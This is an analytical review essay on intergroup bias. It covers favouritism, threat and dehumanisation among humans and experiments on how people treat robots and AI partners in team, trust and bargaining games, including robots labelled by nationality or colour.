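Greenwald and Pettigrew argue that in the United States, favouring one's own group causes more discrimination than hostility toward others does. A white manager who gives a borderline white applicant the benefit of the doubt produces the same callback gap as one who marks a Black applicant down.

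Most discrimination in hiring and housing consists of withholding help, such as not inviting an applicant to an interview or not showing someone a flat, and no one has to be rude or threatening. Greenwald and Pettigrew also point to the common practice of asking good employees to recommend people for vacancies. White workers with mostly white neighbours and friends will mostly recommend white people, so a company can stay almost entirely white without anyone wanting to keep others out.

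To show that people discriminate out of favouritism rather than hostility, a study has to compare how they treat the two groups, and it needs a neutral point to show whether they treated one group well or the other badly. Few studies have both. Greenwald and Pettigrew's best example is a 1971 experiment by Gaertner and Bickman, who telephoned people in Brooklyn, pretended to be stranded drivers who had used their last coin to dial a wrong number, and asked the person who answered to call a mechanic for them. White people made the call for 65% of drivers who sounded white and 53% of drivers who sounded Black. Doing nothing is the neutral point here, so white people discriminated by helping Black callers less often.

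Studies of feelings have found a similar pattern. In two studies, white participants rated Black and white people equally on negative traits but rated white people higher on positive ones. Greenwald and Pettigrew found only seven laboratory studies that let people do something plainly hostile, such as give electric shocks or blasts of noise. None found clear evidence of hostility toward the out-group. In most conditions of the shock studies, white participants gave more shocks to white people than to Black people.

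The weak point in this argument is that the telephone experiment, like the many similar ones that followed, gave people no way to be hostile. Someone who hangs up because he dislikes Black people looks the same as someone who can't be bothered to help a stranger. In the shock studies, participants knew that someone was recording what they did, and the original researchers thought that some were trying not to look prejudiced. Greenwald and Pettigrew acknowledge that ethical rules also make it easier to study help than harm. They add that their conclusion is best established for relations between Black and white Americans, and might not hold in places with long histories of conflict, such as Northern Ireland.

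People sometimes favour a higher-status group over their own. In two studies of tipping, customers, including Black customers, gave larger tips to white taxi drivers and waiters than to Black ones. Audit studies rarely record the race of the manager who made the decision, so they can't show whether managers favour their own group or whether managers of all races favour white applicants.

Nobody has measured what share of discrimination comes from favouritism, so the claim that most of it does is a judgement. The evidence does support the weaker claim that favouritism alone can do a great deal of harm, especially when one group makes nearly all the decisions. Suppose every manager calls back 25% of applicants from their own group and 20% from the other, and 90% of managers belong to group A. Applicants from A then get callbacks 24.5% of the time and equally good applicants from B 20.5% of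 the time, although managers from both groups are equally biased. If half of the managers came from each group, the gap would disappear.

### Threat

Favouritism towards one's own group explains why some job applicants get no callback better than it explains assaults. The FBI counted an average of 2,762 hate crimes a year against Black Americans between 2009 and 2011, and hate crimes involve more than withholding a favour. People may mistreat another group because they feel threatened by it. Psychologists distinguish realistic threat, a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs or resources, from identity threat, a perceived danger to its values or to what makes it distinct.

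Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006), in *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, combined the results of 95 samples. They examined both of these threats and others, such as anxiety about meeting members of the other group. Five types of threat correlated with more negative attitudes toward the out-group, and the strength of some of these correlations depended on the out-group's status. But these are correlations between attitudes. Feeling threatened could make people dislike a group, but people who already dislike a group could also be quicker to see it as a threat.

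Changes over time help with this problem. Quillian and Lee found that the discrimination ratio for applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin was about 40% higher between 2001 and 2010 than in the 1990s, and it stayed high afterwards. The ratios for other minorities did not jump in the same way. The most plausible causes are the attacks of September 11, 2001, the later bombings in Madrid and London, the wars that followed and the politics of immigration from Muslim-majority countries. The applicants' qualifications did not change, and it is hard to see why a terrorist attack would make an employer think a clerk with an Arabic name was worse at the job. But these events came close together, so the data can't show which of them mattered. The data also can't show whether employers themselves felt threatened.

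Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, reanalysed correspondence studies with more than 1.4 million applications and found that discrimination rises when unemployment is high. Realistic threat theory predicts this, since people compete harder for jobs when there are fewer of them. Another possible explanation is that an employer with fifty good applicants instead of five gives up almost nothing by indulging a small preference.

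### Denying that a victim has a mind

People who mistreat a group often talk about its members as if they were animals or objects. Psychologists call this dehumanisation, and many have argued that it makes violence possible by removing the sympathy that would otherwise restrain people. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this is true of only some violence. They define dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to see that someone has a mind, including emotions such as love and anger.

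People do some harm for gain and some because they think the victim deserves it. Someone who buys cheap clothes from a sweatshop doesn't want to hurt the workers and would rather not think about their suffering. Someone who wants a murderer executed wants him to suffer and to understand why, which makes sense only if he has a mind. So denying victims a mind should make it easier to harm them for gain, but not to inflict harm that seems deserved.

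Rai and colleagues tested this in five online experiments. In the first, with 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39, where 0 means no relationship). Seeing less mind in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of executing or killing them (r = −0.01). The second experiment covered only drone strikes. People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but how much mind people saw in terrorists did not predict their support for strikes that killed terrorists.

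The third experiment tested for cause and effect. Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. When the reward was $2 million, participants were more willing to hurt the nameless man (4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7) than John (3.90). When the reason was that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the description made almost no difference (4.04 and 4.13). However, the contrast between the two motives fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and participants only imagined breaking a thumb, which is very different from doing it.

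Participants also changed their view of a victim's mind to suit the harm they were considering. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated him as having less of a mind than people who imagined no harm. In the last experiment the stranger was asleep, which already lowers such ratings. Those who imagined pricking him as punishment for being evil rated him as having *more* of a mind (3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.98 without the pinprick).

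This suggests that dehumanisation can be an excuse for harm as well as a cause of it. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* describes the sociologist Aliza Luft's argument, based partly on the Rwandan genocide, that dehumanising talk may appear after killing has begun, because it eases the killers' guilt and makes the violence seem normal. Philosophers have raised another objection, which Rai and colleagues accept. Perpetrators often humiliate their victims and try to make them understand why they are suffering, and nobody would bother to do that to something they thought had no mind.

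Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. In their 2018 *Reply to Fincher et al.*, Rai and colleagues say their critics agree that failing to see a victim's mind makes it easier to harm them for gain, but want a broader definition of dehumanisation, under which it might also contribute to punishment. A broader definition can combine two possible causes of harm. Calling someone a rat denies that he is human and also calls him disgusting, and either could explain why people want to hurt him. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* supports the second explanation. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little empirical research connects dehumanisation to mass killing.

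### How far the comparison with machines goes

The choice between a person and a machine is nearly always made by a person. This resembles the example in which group A supplied 90% of the managers, except that here the figure is close to 100%, so even a mild preference for humans would have almost nothing to offset it.

Statistical discrimination also applies easily to AI systems. A manager who had a bad experience with one chatbot may assume that the next one is as bad, even if it is much better. A correspondence study would be harder to adapt, because labelling an applicant as an AI changes more than its group. The employer would also infer, for example, that the applicant can work all night and can't be held legally responsible for a mistake, so the employer may have sound reasons to prefer the human.

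Psychologists distinguish two kinds of threat, and machines can seem to pose both. They can take jobs, and they can do things that people had thought only humans could do. The rise in discrimination after 2001 suggests that people can be treated worse within a few years even though they themselves have not changed.

People who mistreat other humans have to ignore a mind that is plainly there, whereas most people already assume that machines have little or no mind. If Rai and colleagues are right, this assumption should make people careless about harming machines when they have something to gain, but should not make them want to hurt machines. Someone who wants to punish a machine would first have to see it as able to deserve punishment, and the experiment with the sleeping stranger suggests that angry people may do so.

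Civil rights law protects people but not machines, and few people would be embarrassed to say they prefer a human. Bias against machines should therefore be more open than racial bias, and people's survey answers may be closer to what they do. Machines also have no neighbours, old classmates or sick children, so they lack the personal connections through which much human favouritism works.

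## Experiments that place machines in social groups

Most experiments on group bias toward machines assign a robot a nationality, a skin colour or a place on a team. They use the same robot throughout and change only the group it supposedly belongs to, much as a correspondence study changes the name on a job application.

### Robots with a nationality

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, asked German students to rate a humanoid robot. *Robot prejudice* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the 78 students thought they were helping to improve a prototype and all saw the same pictures. Half read that the robot was named Armin and was developed in Germany, while the other half read that it was named Arman and came from a Turkish university. Students who rated Armin found it warmer and better designed, thought it had more of a mind, felt closer to it and were more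 willing to live with it.

The students may have favoured their own nation, or they may have thought that Germans build better robots. The experiment included no Turkish students, who might well think the same. A belief about engineering explains the ratings of design more easily than the ratings of warmth. But *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* found that people apply their ideas about how warm and competent a country's inhabitants are to robots supposedly made there, so even the warmth ratings could reflect a stereotype about Turks.

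Some evidence suggests that stereotypes do not fully explain the bias. Häring and colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrary categories, with no stereotypes attached, produced a similar bias toward robots. *Evaluating biases for robots* (2026) compared robots presented as American, Chinese or Mexican. The American version did clearly better, while the results for the other two were mixed. This pattern could reflect either in-group favouritism among Americans or a high opinion of American technology.

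People give up nothing when they rate a robot, so their behaviour is better evidence than their ratings. In Häring and colleagues' card game, some participants had the "German" robot MAIK as their partner and the "Egyptian" robot MALIK as their competitor, and others had the reverse. Each participant awarded seven points by choosing which robot's noun best fitted an adjective. Favouring the partner improved a participant's chance of entering a lottery for 50 euros.

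When the German robot MAIK was the partner, it got an average of 1.71 points more than the Egyptian robot MALIK, but MALIK led by only 0.90 points when it was the partner. Seven points can't be split evenly, so anyone who favoured their partner at all gave it a lead of at least one point. An average below one means that some participants gave more points to their German competitor than to their Egyptian partner. Häring and colleagues conclude that people cooperated more with the German robot, but they compared each average with the minimum lead of one point, not with the other average. With data from only 37 people, the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant.

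Cooperating with MALIK did not make participants rate it more highly or feel closer to it. Among humans, working with members of an out-group usually improves attitudes toward them. A single card game may be too short to have that effect.

### Robots with a skin colour

The best-known experiment on race and robots uses a task that the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues designed after police in New York killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man who was taking out his wallet. Participants see pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. In a pattern known as shooter bias, they are quicker to shoot an armed man if he is Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he is white.

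In 2018, Christoph Bartneck, Kumar Yogeeswaran and their colleagues published an experiment with robots coloured to look Black or white. In the podcast episode *Robots and Racism*, Bartneck (2019) says participants showed the same bias toward the robots that people show toward humans. The researchers then ran a second experiment that added a brown robot, and the bias disappeared.

Yogeeswaran suggests several reasons why the bias went away when a third colour was added. Seeing three colours may have made participants think less in terms of groups, or changed how they saw the darkest robot. Participants also associated the brown robot with several ethnic groups, whose stereotypes differ. Whatever the reason, the bias can't be a fixed response to dark robots. In the first experiment, colour may have influenced people partly because it was one of the few things that differed between the pictures.

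Yogeeswaran also says he was unsure how much weight to give the first study, because many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. He later came to think the results were fairly robust, which is hard to reconcile with the second experiment. He also says an object's colour alone might influence people. Researchers could test this by repeating the task with dark and light machines that look nothing like people. If the bias remained, it would have little to do with seeing the robots as Black or white.

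Even the human version of the task may not measure in-group favouritism. Black participants showed the same bias as white ones, which suggests that the bias reflects a stereotype that everyone in the culture knows.

Jarrett complained that Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt had not measured how prejudiced their students were against Turks. Eyssel's team did measure prejudice in a later American experiment, which she describes in Bartneck's podcast. White Americans rated either a lighter or a darker robot, and on average they attributed equal amounts of mind to both. But participants who were more prejudiced against Black people rated the darker robot differently from those who were less prejudiced. This suggests that people bring their existing prejudices to robots, even when average ratings of the robots don't differ.

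Also in the podcast, Megan Strait describes an analysis of YouTube comments about three very human-like female robots. Nadine, which looks white, received fewer comments that were violent, sexually objectifying or based on stereotypes than Bina48, which looks Black, or Yangyang, which looks Chinese. These comments come from ordinary life, but the comparison involves only one robot of each race, and people may have reacted to other differences between the robots.

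In all of these studies, both the favoured and the disfavoured targets were robots. An experiment that compares loyalty to a group with loyalty to humans needs both people and robots in each group.

### People and robots on the same team

Nass and colleagues found that calling a student and a computer a team had no detectable effect. In *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour*, Deligianis, Stanton and colleagues (2017) similarly put people into a "robot" group or a "computer" group before a game with a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, report that people in the out-group sat further away from the robot. But the grouping was more than a label, because it also indicated how suited people were to working with robots.

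*Our Robots, Our Team*, by the psychologist Marlena Fraune, describes an experiment that gave people a chance to do harm. The participants were 81 students in New Mexico, who came to the laboratory four at a time. Each team had two students and two robots, all wearing red or blue armbands. For 45 of the students, the robots were Naos that greeted them in English. The other 36 had iRobot Creates, which look like robot vacuum cleaners and only beeped.

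The teams guessed the prices of things like couches and watches, and the team whose average guess was closer won the round. One member of the winning team then assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players, including themselves. The volumes ranged from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a chart marked 120 decibels as the threshold of pain. The experimenter told students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise about as unpleasant. Each student actually played alone with a computer that simulated the other players, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

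Students gave quieter blasts to teammates than to opponents, and quieter blasts to humans than to robots. Fraune measured each effect with partial eta squared, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained. The effect was 0.589 for group membership and 0.181 for being human or robot. Students even gave quieter blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team (0.235).

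These numbers say more about the order of the students' preferences than about their strength, because students could give each volume to only one player. Fraune set this rule to stop them from giving everyone the same volume out of fairness. Suppose a student cares slightly more about teammates than about opponents, and even more slightly about humans than about robots. She wants to keep the noise down, so she uses the eight quietest levels:

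| Players | Volumes (decibels) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on her team, including herself | 80 and 85 | 82.5 |
| Robots on her team | 90 and 95 | 92.5 |
| Humans on the other team | 100 and 105 | 102.5 |
| Robots on the other team | 110 and 115 | 112.5 |

Her opponents get 20 decibels more than her teammates, and the robots get 10 decibels more than the humans, although she hardly cares about either difference. A student with much stronger feelings could make the same choices. So the experiment shows that students who had to rank the players tended to give priority to their team, then to humans, but not how much harm they would do to a human opponent if they were free to treat everyone equally.

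Students did not spare their robot teammates because they thought these robots had richer minds than people. They rated every player on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 stood for an average human:

| Players | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on own team | 5.66 | 5.72 |
| Robots on own team | 3.67 | 4.22 |
| Humans on other team | 5.46 | 5.54 |
| Robots on other team | 3.92 | 4.36 |

Fraune writes at one point that students attributed more experience and agency to robot teammates than to human opponents, but her table of averages shows the opposite.

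Students gave louder blasts to human opponents than to robot teammates, even though they thought the humans more capable of feeling. But when asked whether each player had felt pain from the noise, they gave average ratings of 3.68 for robot teammates and 3.25 for human opponents, and Fraune found no significant difference. They seem to have accepted, at least roughly, that the noise hurt the robots as much as the people. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone would hurt a human to spare a machine that they believed felt nothing.

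The pain ratings also make it harder to explain why students gave humans quieter blasts than robots. If students thought the noise hurt both equally, they must have had another reason to favour humans, possibly bias against machines. However, they still attributed much less experience to robots in general, so they may have cared less about a robot's pain or not really believed in it.

It is also unclear why students favoured their teammates. Students who felt closer to their teammates, or found them more useful, gave them quieter blasts, but such feelings about opponents didn't predict how loud the opponents' blasts were. Fraune interprets this as attachment to their own team rather than hostility to the other one. But a teammate's guesses also helped decide whether the student won, so the experiment can't separate the effect of belonging to a team from the effect of depending on it. The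 same kind of shared stake made students warm to the computer in Nass and colleagues' study.

Retaliation is unlikely to explain much of this favouritism. Fraune had programmed opponents to give somewhat louder blasts than teammates, which may have provoked participants, but participants in an earlier experiment favoured their teammates before they had heard any noise.

The robots' appearance mattered less than Fraune expected. Students treated the Naos more like humans than they did the Creates, but they still treated Creates on their own team better than humans on the opposing team.

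In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, Dorina de Jong and her colleagues describe online experiments in which teams of two competed to react fastest to a square on a screen. To measure empathy and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune), they asked participants after each round to rate how good and how bad the result made them feel for each player, using sliders from 0 to 1.

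In the two experiments with robots, each participant played with two robots and one other supposedly human player. One experiment had 87 participants and used Cozmos, which are small mechanical robots. The other had 93 participants and used Naos. The teams changed every ten rounds, so the same robot was a teammate in one block and an opponent in the next. This is close to the ideal experiment, in which only the machine's group changes.

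Participants felt better about a teammate's win than an opponent's, and better about an opponent's loss than a teammate's. Whether the other player was a human or a robot made almost no difference. In the Cozmo experiment, participants felt 0.35 better about a human opponent's loss than about their own, and 0.34 better about a robot opponent's loss. The researchers had predicted a stronger bias toward humans.

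People may have reported feeling good about their opponents' loss because they were pleased with their own win. The participant won whenever the opponents lost, and the fastest tenth of teams would get a bonus of 20 pounds. A robot's loss was worth as many points as a human's, which would explain why the ratings were so similar. In Fraune's study, where the noise blasts had no effect on the score, students did favour humans.

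*Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) suggests that a robot colleague can weaken people's identification with their team, and that humans can feel their identity is threatened when they are in the minority. If so, being a teammate could protect a robot less as robots become more numerous. But Fraune cites earlier work in which it made little difference whether a team of four included one, two or three robots.

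### When a robot teammate disagrees

People are sometimes harsher toward a member of their own group who breaks its norms than toward an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Steain and colleagues tested whether this effect applies to robots.

Researchers told psychology students in Sydney that two Nao robots ran on different software. "Psyc Bot" supposedly used an algorithm from psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" one from engineers in Cape Town. The students watched cups move around a screen, said which one hid an object, and then heard the robots' answers. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots.

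In the first experiment, with 18 students, the robots behaved alike. The students liked Psyc Bot, the robot from their own group, better than Eng Bot. Fifteen chose it for a further task, and on average the students sat 136 centimetres from it and 150 from Eng Bot. But they did not trust it more, and were no more likely to take its advice than Eng Bot's. When both robots gave the same alternative answer, students adopted it 54% of the time, compared with 22% when an answer came from only one robot.

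In the second experiment, with 72 students, one robot was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Students never learned who was right, so they would have noticed the difference as one robot disagreeing with them more often. When that robot was Psyc Bot, they rated it as less intelligent, trustworthy, warm and human-like than Eng Bot, and sat further from it (151 centimetres, compared with 134).

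But in this comparison, Eng Bot also disagreed less, so students may have just preferred the more agreeable robot. A black sheep effect requires people to treat a disagreeable robot worse when it belongs to their own group than when it doesn't. Steain and colleagues' averages imply that students sat about 144 centimetres from Eng Bot when it was disagreeable, and only about 7 centimetres farther from Psyc Bot when it was disagreeable. That difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

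The questionnaire results better support a black sheep effect, because students rated a disagreeable Psyc Bot, their own group's robot, more negatively than a disagreeable Eng Bot. The advice-taking results suggest the opposite, because frequent disagreement made students less willing to adopt Eng Bot's answers but made no significant difference for Psyc Bot. Students may have been more annoyed by disagreement from their own group's robot and still have taken it more seriously. The experiment did not test disloyalty, such as a robot helping the other side, which might provoke a much stronger reaction.

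### AI that gives the same answer or a different one

Deschrijver and Ramsey found that disagreement between humans can lead to worse treatment even when there are no groups. With Mike Zhuang and Ofir Turel, they used the same method to compare human and AI partners in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. They predicted that people would discriminate more against AI, because many people distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform well.

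The 500 American participants saw a cloud of dots for a second and a half and said whether there were more or fewer than a given number. The cloud always contained exactly that number, so neither answer was right. They then read that another agent had done the same task. The agent was a human for about half of them and an AI for the rest. The instructions were otherwise identical.

Participants then worked through twelve matrices of the kind Tajfel used. Each pair of payments set what the agent would get if its answer had matched the participant's and what it would get if it had not. Participants rewarded matching answers whether the agent was a human or an AI. In the AI condition, the average pull scores, which can range from −12 to 12, were 3.46, 3.04 and 1.26 for the three types of matrix. The estimated difference between the human and AI conditions was 0.047, with a 95% interval from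 −0.52 to 0.61. The average score was about 2.6, so the two conditions are unlikely to differ by more than about a quarter of that in either direction. Trust in AI, familiarity with it and attitudes toward it did not predict the scores.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that discrimination depends less on who the recipient is than on whether the recipient made the same choice. This is probably too broad. A pull score measures how much a partner's reward depends on agreement, but it doesn't directly measure how generous people are to AI partners overall. Someone could give less to every AI than to every human and still reward agreement equally in both. The experiment is good evidence that people don't punish an AI more than a human for disagreeing about dots, but it provides little evidence about how much less, if at all, people give a partner because it is labeled an AI.

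Zhuang and colleagues suggest that participants treated humans and AI similarly because they responded to the AI socially without thinking about it, as the "computers are social actors" programme would predict. But participants may not have thought about the recipient at all. The researchers deliberately left vague what an AI would do with money. A participant who thought carefully about that question should have been indifferent to the AI's payment, but most people's choices followed the same pattern for humans and AI, which suggests that few thought carefully about it. Participants used the one fact the matrices gave them to act on, which was whether the answers matched.

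The task also gave participants little reason to draw on what they know about AI. They could treat the number of dots as a matter of opinion, although counting dots is easy for a computer. Zhuang and colleagues expect different results with mathematical problems, where an AI that disagrees is probably right. Moral questions could also change the result, because people care more about being right about them and may resent a machine contradicting them.

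### Small samples, deception and short encounters

With 39 students rating each robot, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. If the true effect had been 0.32 standard deviations, the average that Balliet and colleagues found for in-group favouritism in human cooperation, an experiment of that size would have detected it less than a third of the time. The effects that small experiments do detect therefore tend to be overestimates. De Jong and Fraune partly avoided this problem by having every participant respond to all four kinds of player, which makes comparisons more precise than if each participant had responded to only one.

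All of the games relied on deception. The robots followed scripts or instructions from a hidden experimenter, and most of the other players did not exist. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, 32 people said they doubted there was another participant or questioned the story about paying an AI. Excluding them did not change the result, but other participants may have had doubts they didn't mention. De Jong and colleagues found a bias toward teammates both among people who believed they were playing against robots and among those who thought the players were human. This supports the existence of the bias, but it also means that the average response to a "robot" includes responses from people who didn't think it was one.

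The encounters were also short. Zhuang and colleagues' experiment took about 17 minutes, and de Jong's about 30. Fraune's students had only just met their robots and never saw how each robot played, so they could judge it by little besides its team and appearance. Someone who has worked with a machine for a year knows whether it is reliable and may care much less about its group. Or they may have become attached to it, as Fraune says soldiers did to bomb-disposal robots that they hesitated to send into danger.

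Nobody in these experiments stood to lose a job to a machine, and the participants' rivals were rarely all machines. Fraune put two humans and two robots on each team, so students could not be loyal to both their team and humans in general. De Jong's participants spent one block of ten rounds with a human partner against two robots, but the main analysis combines those rounds with the others. The data are public, so someone could check whether people enjoyed the robots' losses more when two humans played against two robots.

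## Bargaining and sharing games with AI partners

In most of the experiments with robots, people could favour one player over another without giving anything up. Economists prefer games in which being kind to another player costs money. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split. In a trust game, the first player can take a small safe payment or hand the decision to a second player, who either splits a larger sum or keeps it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

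Researchers have run all three games with partners that people believed to be AI systems. People usually treated the AI worse than they treated a human, but in some games they treated both the same. The differences between the games give the best clues to why people treat AI worse.

### Less generosity, about as much trust

Zhou and colleagues could combine results from 146 of the studies they reviewed. They report effects as Hedges' g, which can be read like the d used for human groups. A negative g means people did less of something with an agent than with a human.

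| Response | Studies | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in dictator games | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as moral acts and guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

An effect size of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen person with a human partner would be more generous than a randomly chosen person with an agent about 68% of the time. There are only nine studies, but their results agree fairly well. All predate the current generation of chatbots. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the studies of generative AI they found met their criteria.

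These results look different from favouritism between human groups. In Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis, the bias was 0.19 for simple generosity and 0.42 when the players depended on each other. With machines, the gap is more than three times 0.19 when people are simply being generous, and it almost disappears when they have to rely on the partner or anticipate its choices. The two meta-analyses sort games differently, so the exact numbers aren't comparable. Still, if people were just extending their usual in-group favouritism to the human race, we would expect the bias to be larger when players depend on each other.

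De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, argue that people treat computers worse because of group bias, seeing humans as the in-group and computers as the out-group. In their first experiment, 47 people played dictator games with supposed humans and with computers. They had 20 lottery tickets to share, and on average they gave 32.6% to a human and 15.4% to a computer. But the researchers had told them that nobody would get the prize if a computer won the lottery. Any ticket given to a computer was therefore wasted, so even someone with no bias against machines had a good reason to keep the tickets.

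In the second experiment, 184 people at a business school each played with either a human or a computer. The partner had a virtual face from the participant's own ethnic group or from another. Humans got 20.6% and computers 15.4%. Ethnicity made a bigger difference, with partners getting 23.3% if their face was from the participant's own group and 12.8% if it wasn't. De Melo and colleagues found no sign that computers were an exception. A computer's face doesn't change how much use it has for money, so this difference can't be explained by who would enjoy the prize. Participants were extending a bias between human groups to machines.

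The third experiment set the two kinds of group against each other. Six players formed two groups of three, and the participant had 30 tickets to invest. Each ticket could stay in the participant's private account, go into a group account that multiplied it by 2.5 and split it among the group's three members, or go into a common account that multiplied it by 4 and split it among all six players. The researchers measured favouritism as the percentage of tickets put in the group account minus the percentage put in the common account.

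| Participant's own group | Other group | Favouritism toward own group |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | 12.6 points |
| Computers | Computers | 14.3 points |
| Humans | Computers | 7.8 points |
| Computers | Humans | 0.7 points |

The last row fits de Melo and colleagues' prediction that loyalty to computer teammates and loyalty to humans would cancel out. But their theory also predicts the strongest favouritism in the third row, where humans face computers, and favouritism was weaker there than in the first two rows. With only about 30 people in each condition, both results could easily be noise.

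### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Someone who refuses to cooperate with a machine may expect it to defect, or may expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a series of games to find out which. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and had it cooperate exactly as often as people in the same role had.

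In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The first player had already cooperated by the time the second chose, so the second player didn't have to predict what the first would do.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
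|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. First players, who could not exploit anyone, treated the AI no worse than a human. But second players were less than half as likely to share with an AI that had just trusted them as with a human who had done the same.

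Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. The results in the two games were similar, though weaker. In the prisoner's dilemma, among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

Karpus and colleagues included the stag hunt to check whether people just wanted to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 50 points and leaves the partner with none, while cooperating would have given both of them 100. Anyone who cared mainly about beating a machine should have given up the extra 50 points to do so, but few people did. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. The researchers attributed this small drop to people being less confident that the AI would cooperate.

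These results are some of the best evidence against out-group hostility. The boys in Tajfel's experiments sometimes gave up points for their own group to stay ahead of the other group, whereas these participants mostly treated the AI worse only when they earned more by doing so.

Researchers can miss a difference in how people treat human and AI partners if they look only at how often people cooperate. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 52% of participants cooperated with humans and 49% with AI agents, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants were also asked what they expected their partner to do. Among those who defected against a human, 29.5% expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 40.6% of those who defected against an AI. As shares of all participants, about 14% exploited a human in this way and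 21% exploited an AI. Defection out of distrust was slightly less common with AI, at about 30% compared with 34% with humans. People trusted the AI a little more but also took advantage of it more often, and these differences partly cancelled out in the overall cooperation rates.

A lack of guilt may help explain why people exploit AI partners. Karpus and colleagues found that people felt guilty after exploiting a human but not after exploiting an AI. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*.

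### Japan and the United States

If people exploited machines simply because machines feel nothing, they should do so about equally often everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with humans 41% of the time and with AI agents 42%. As second players in the trust game, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% of Americans. The researchers describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan. This is slightly too strong, because the ten-point drop in the trust game is in the usual direction and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan than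 in the United States is much better, although it comes mostly from the trust game.

People who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. The Japanese participants were also less happy about winning. Since the two groups played the same games for similar amounts of money, the low guilt in the United States can't be an automatic response to machines.

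The cause of the difference is less clear. The researchers cite a survey in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can experience emotions, so Japanese participants may have felt that the AI could be wronged. Group bias could explain the difference equally well, since the researchers also cite work showing that Japanese pictures often present humans and robots as partners, while Western ones often present them as strangers or opponents. Liking robots is a worse explanation, because a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in Western countries do. The researchers did not ask the players how much mind they saw in the AI, or whether they saw it as part of their own group.

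### The cost of the AI label in group bargaining

To measure the AI label penalty, researchers have to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what they tell people about the partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues paired people with a human or a bot and sometimes lied about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

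In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) avoided the problem of matching an AI to a human by using only human players. They put Americans into groups of three and told each player whether each of the other two was supposedly a human or an AI. Players didn't know their own labels. The final sample had 2,234 people.

In each round, the three players had 12 points to divide. Any two could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A deal became final once at least two players had stuck to it for ten seconds. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of the round and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing after two minutes. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

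In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of £0.879 per round and players labelled AI earned £0.725, about 18% less. These averages weight every round equally, so they differ very slightly from the ones above. Godazgar and colleagues split the gap into two parts, because a player can earn less either by being left out of a deal or by getting less in the deals they join.

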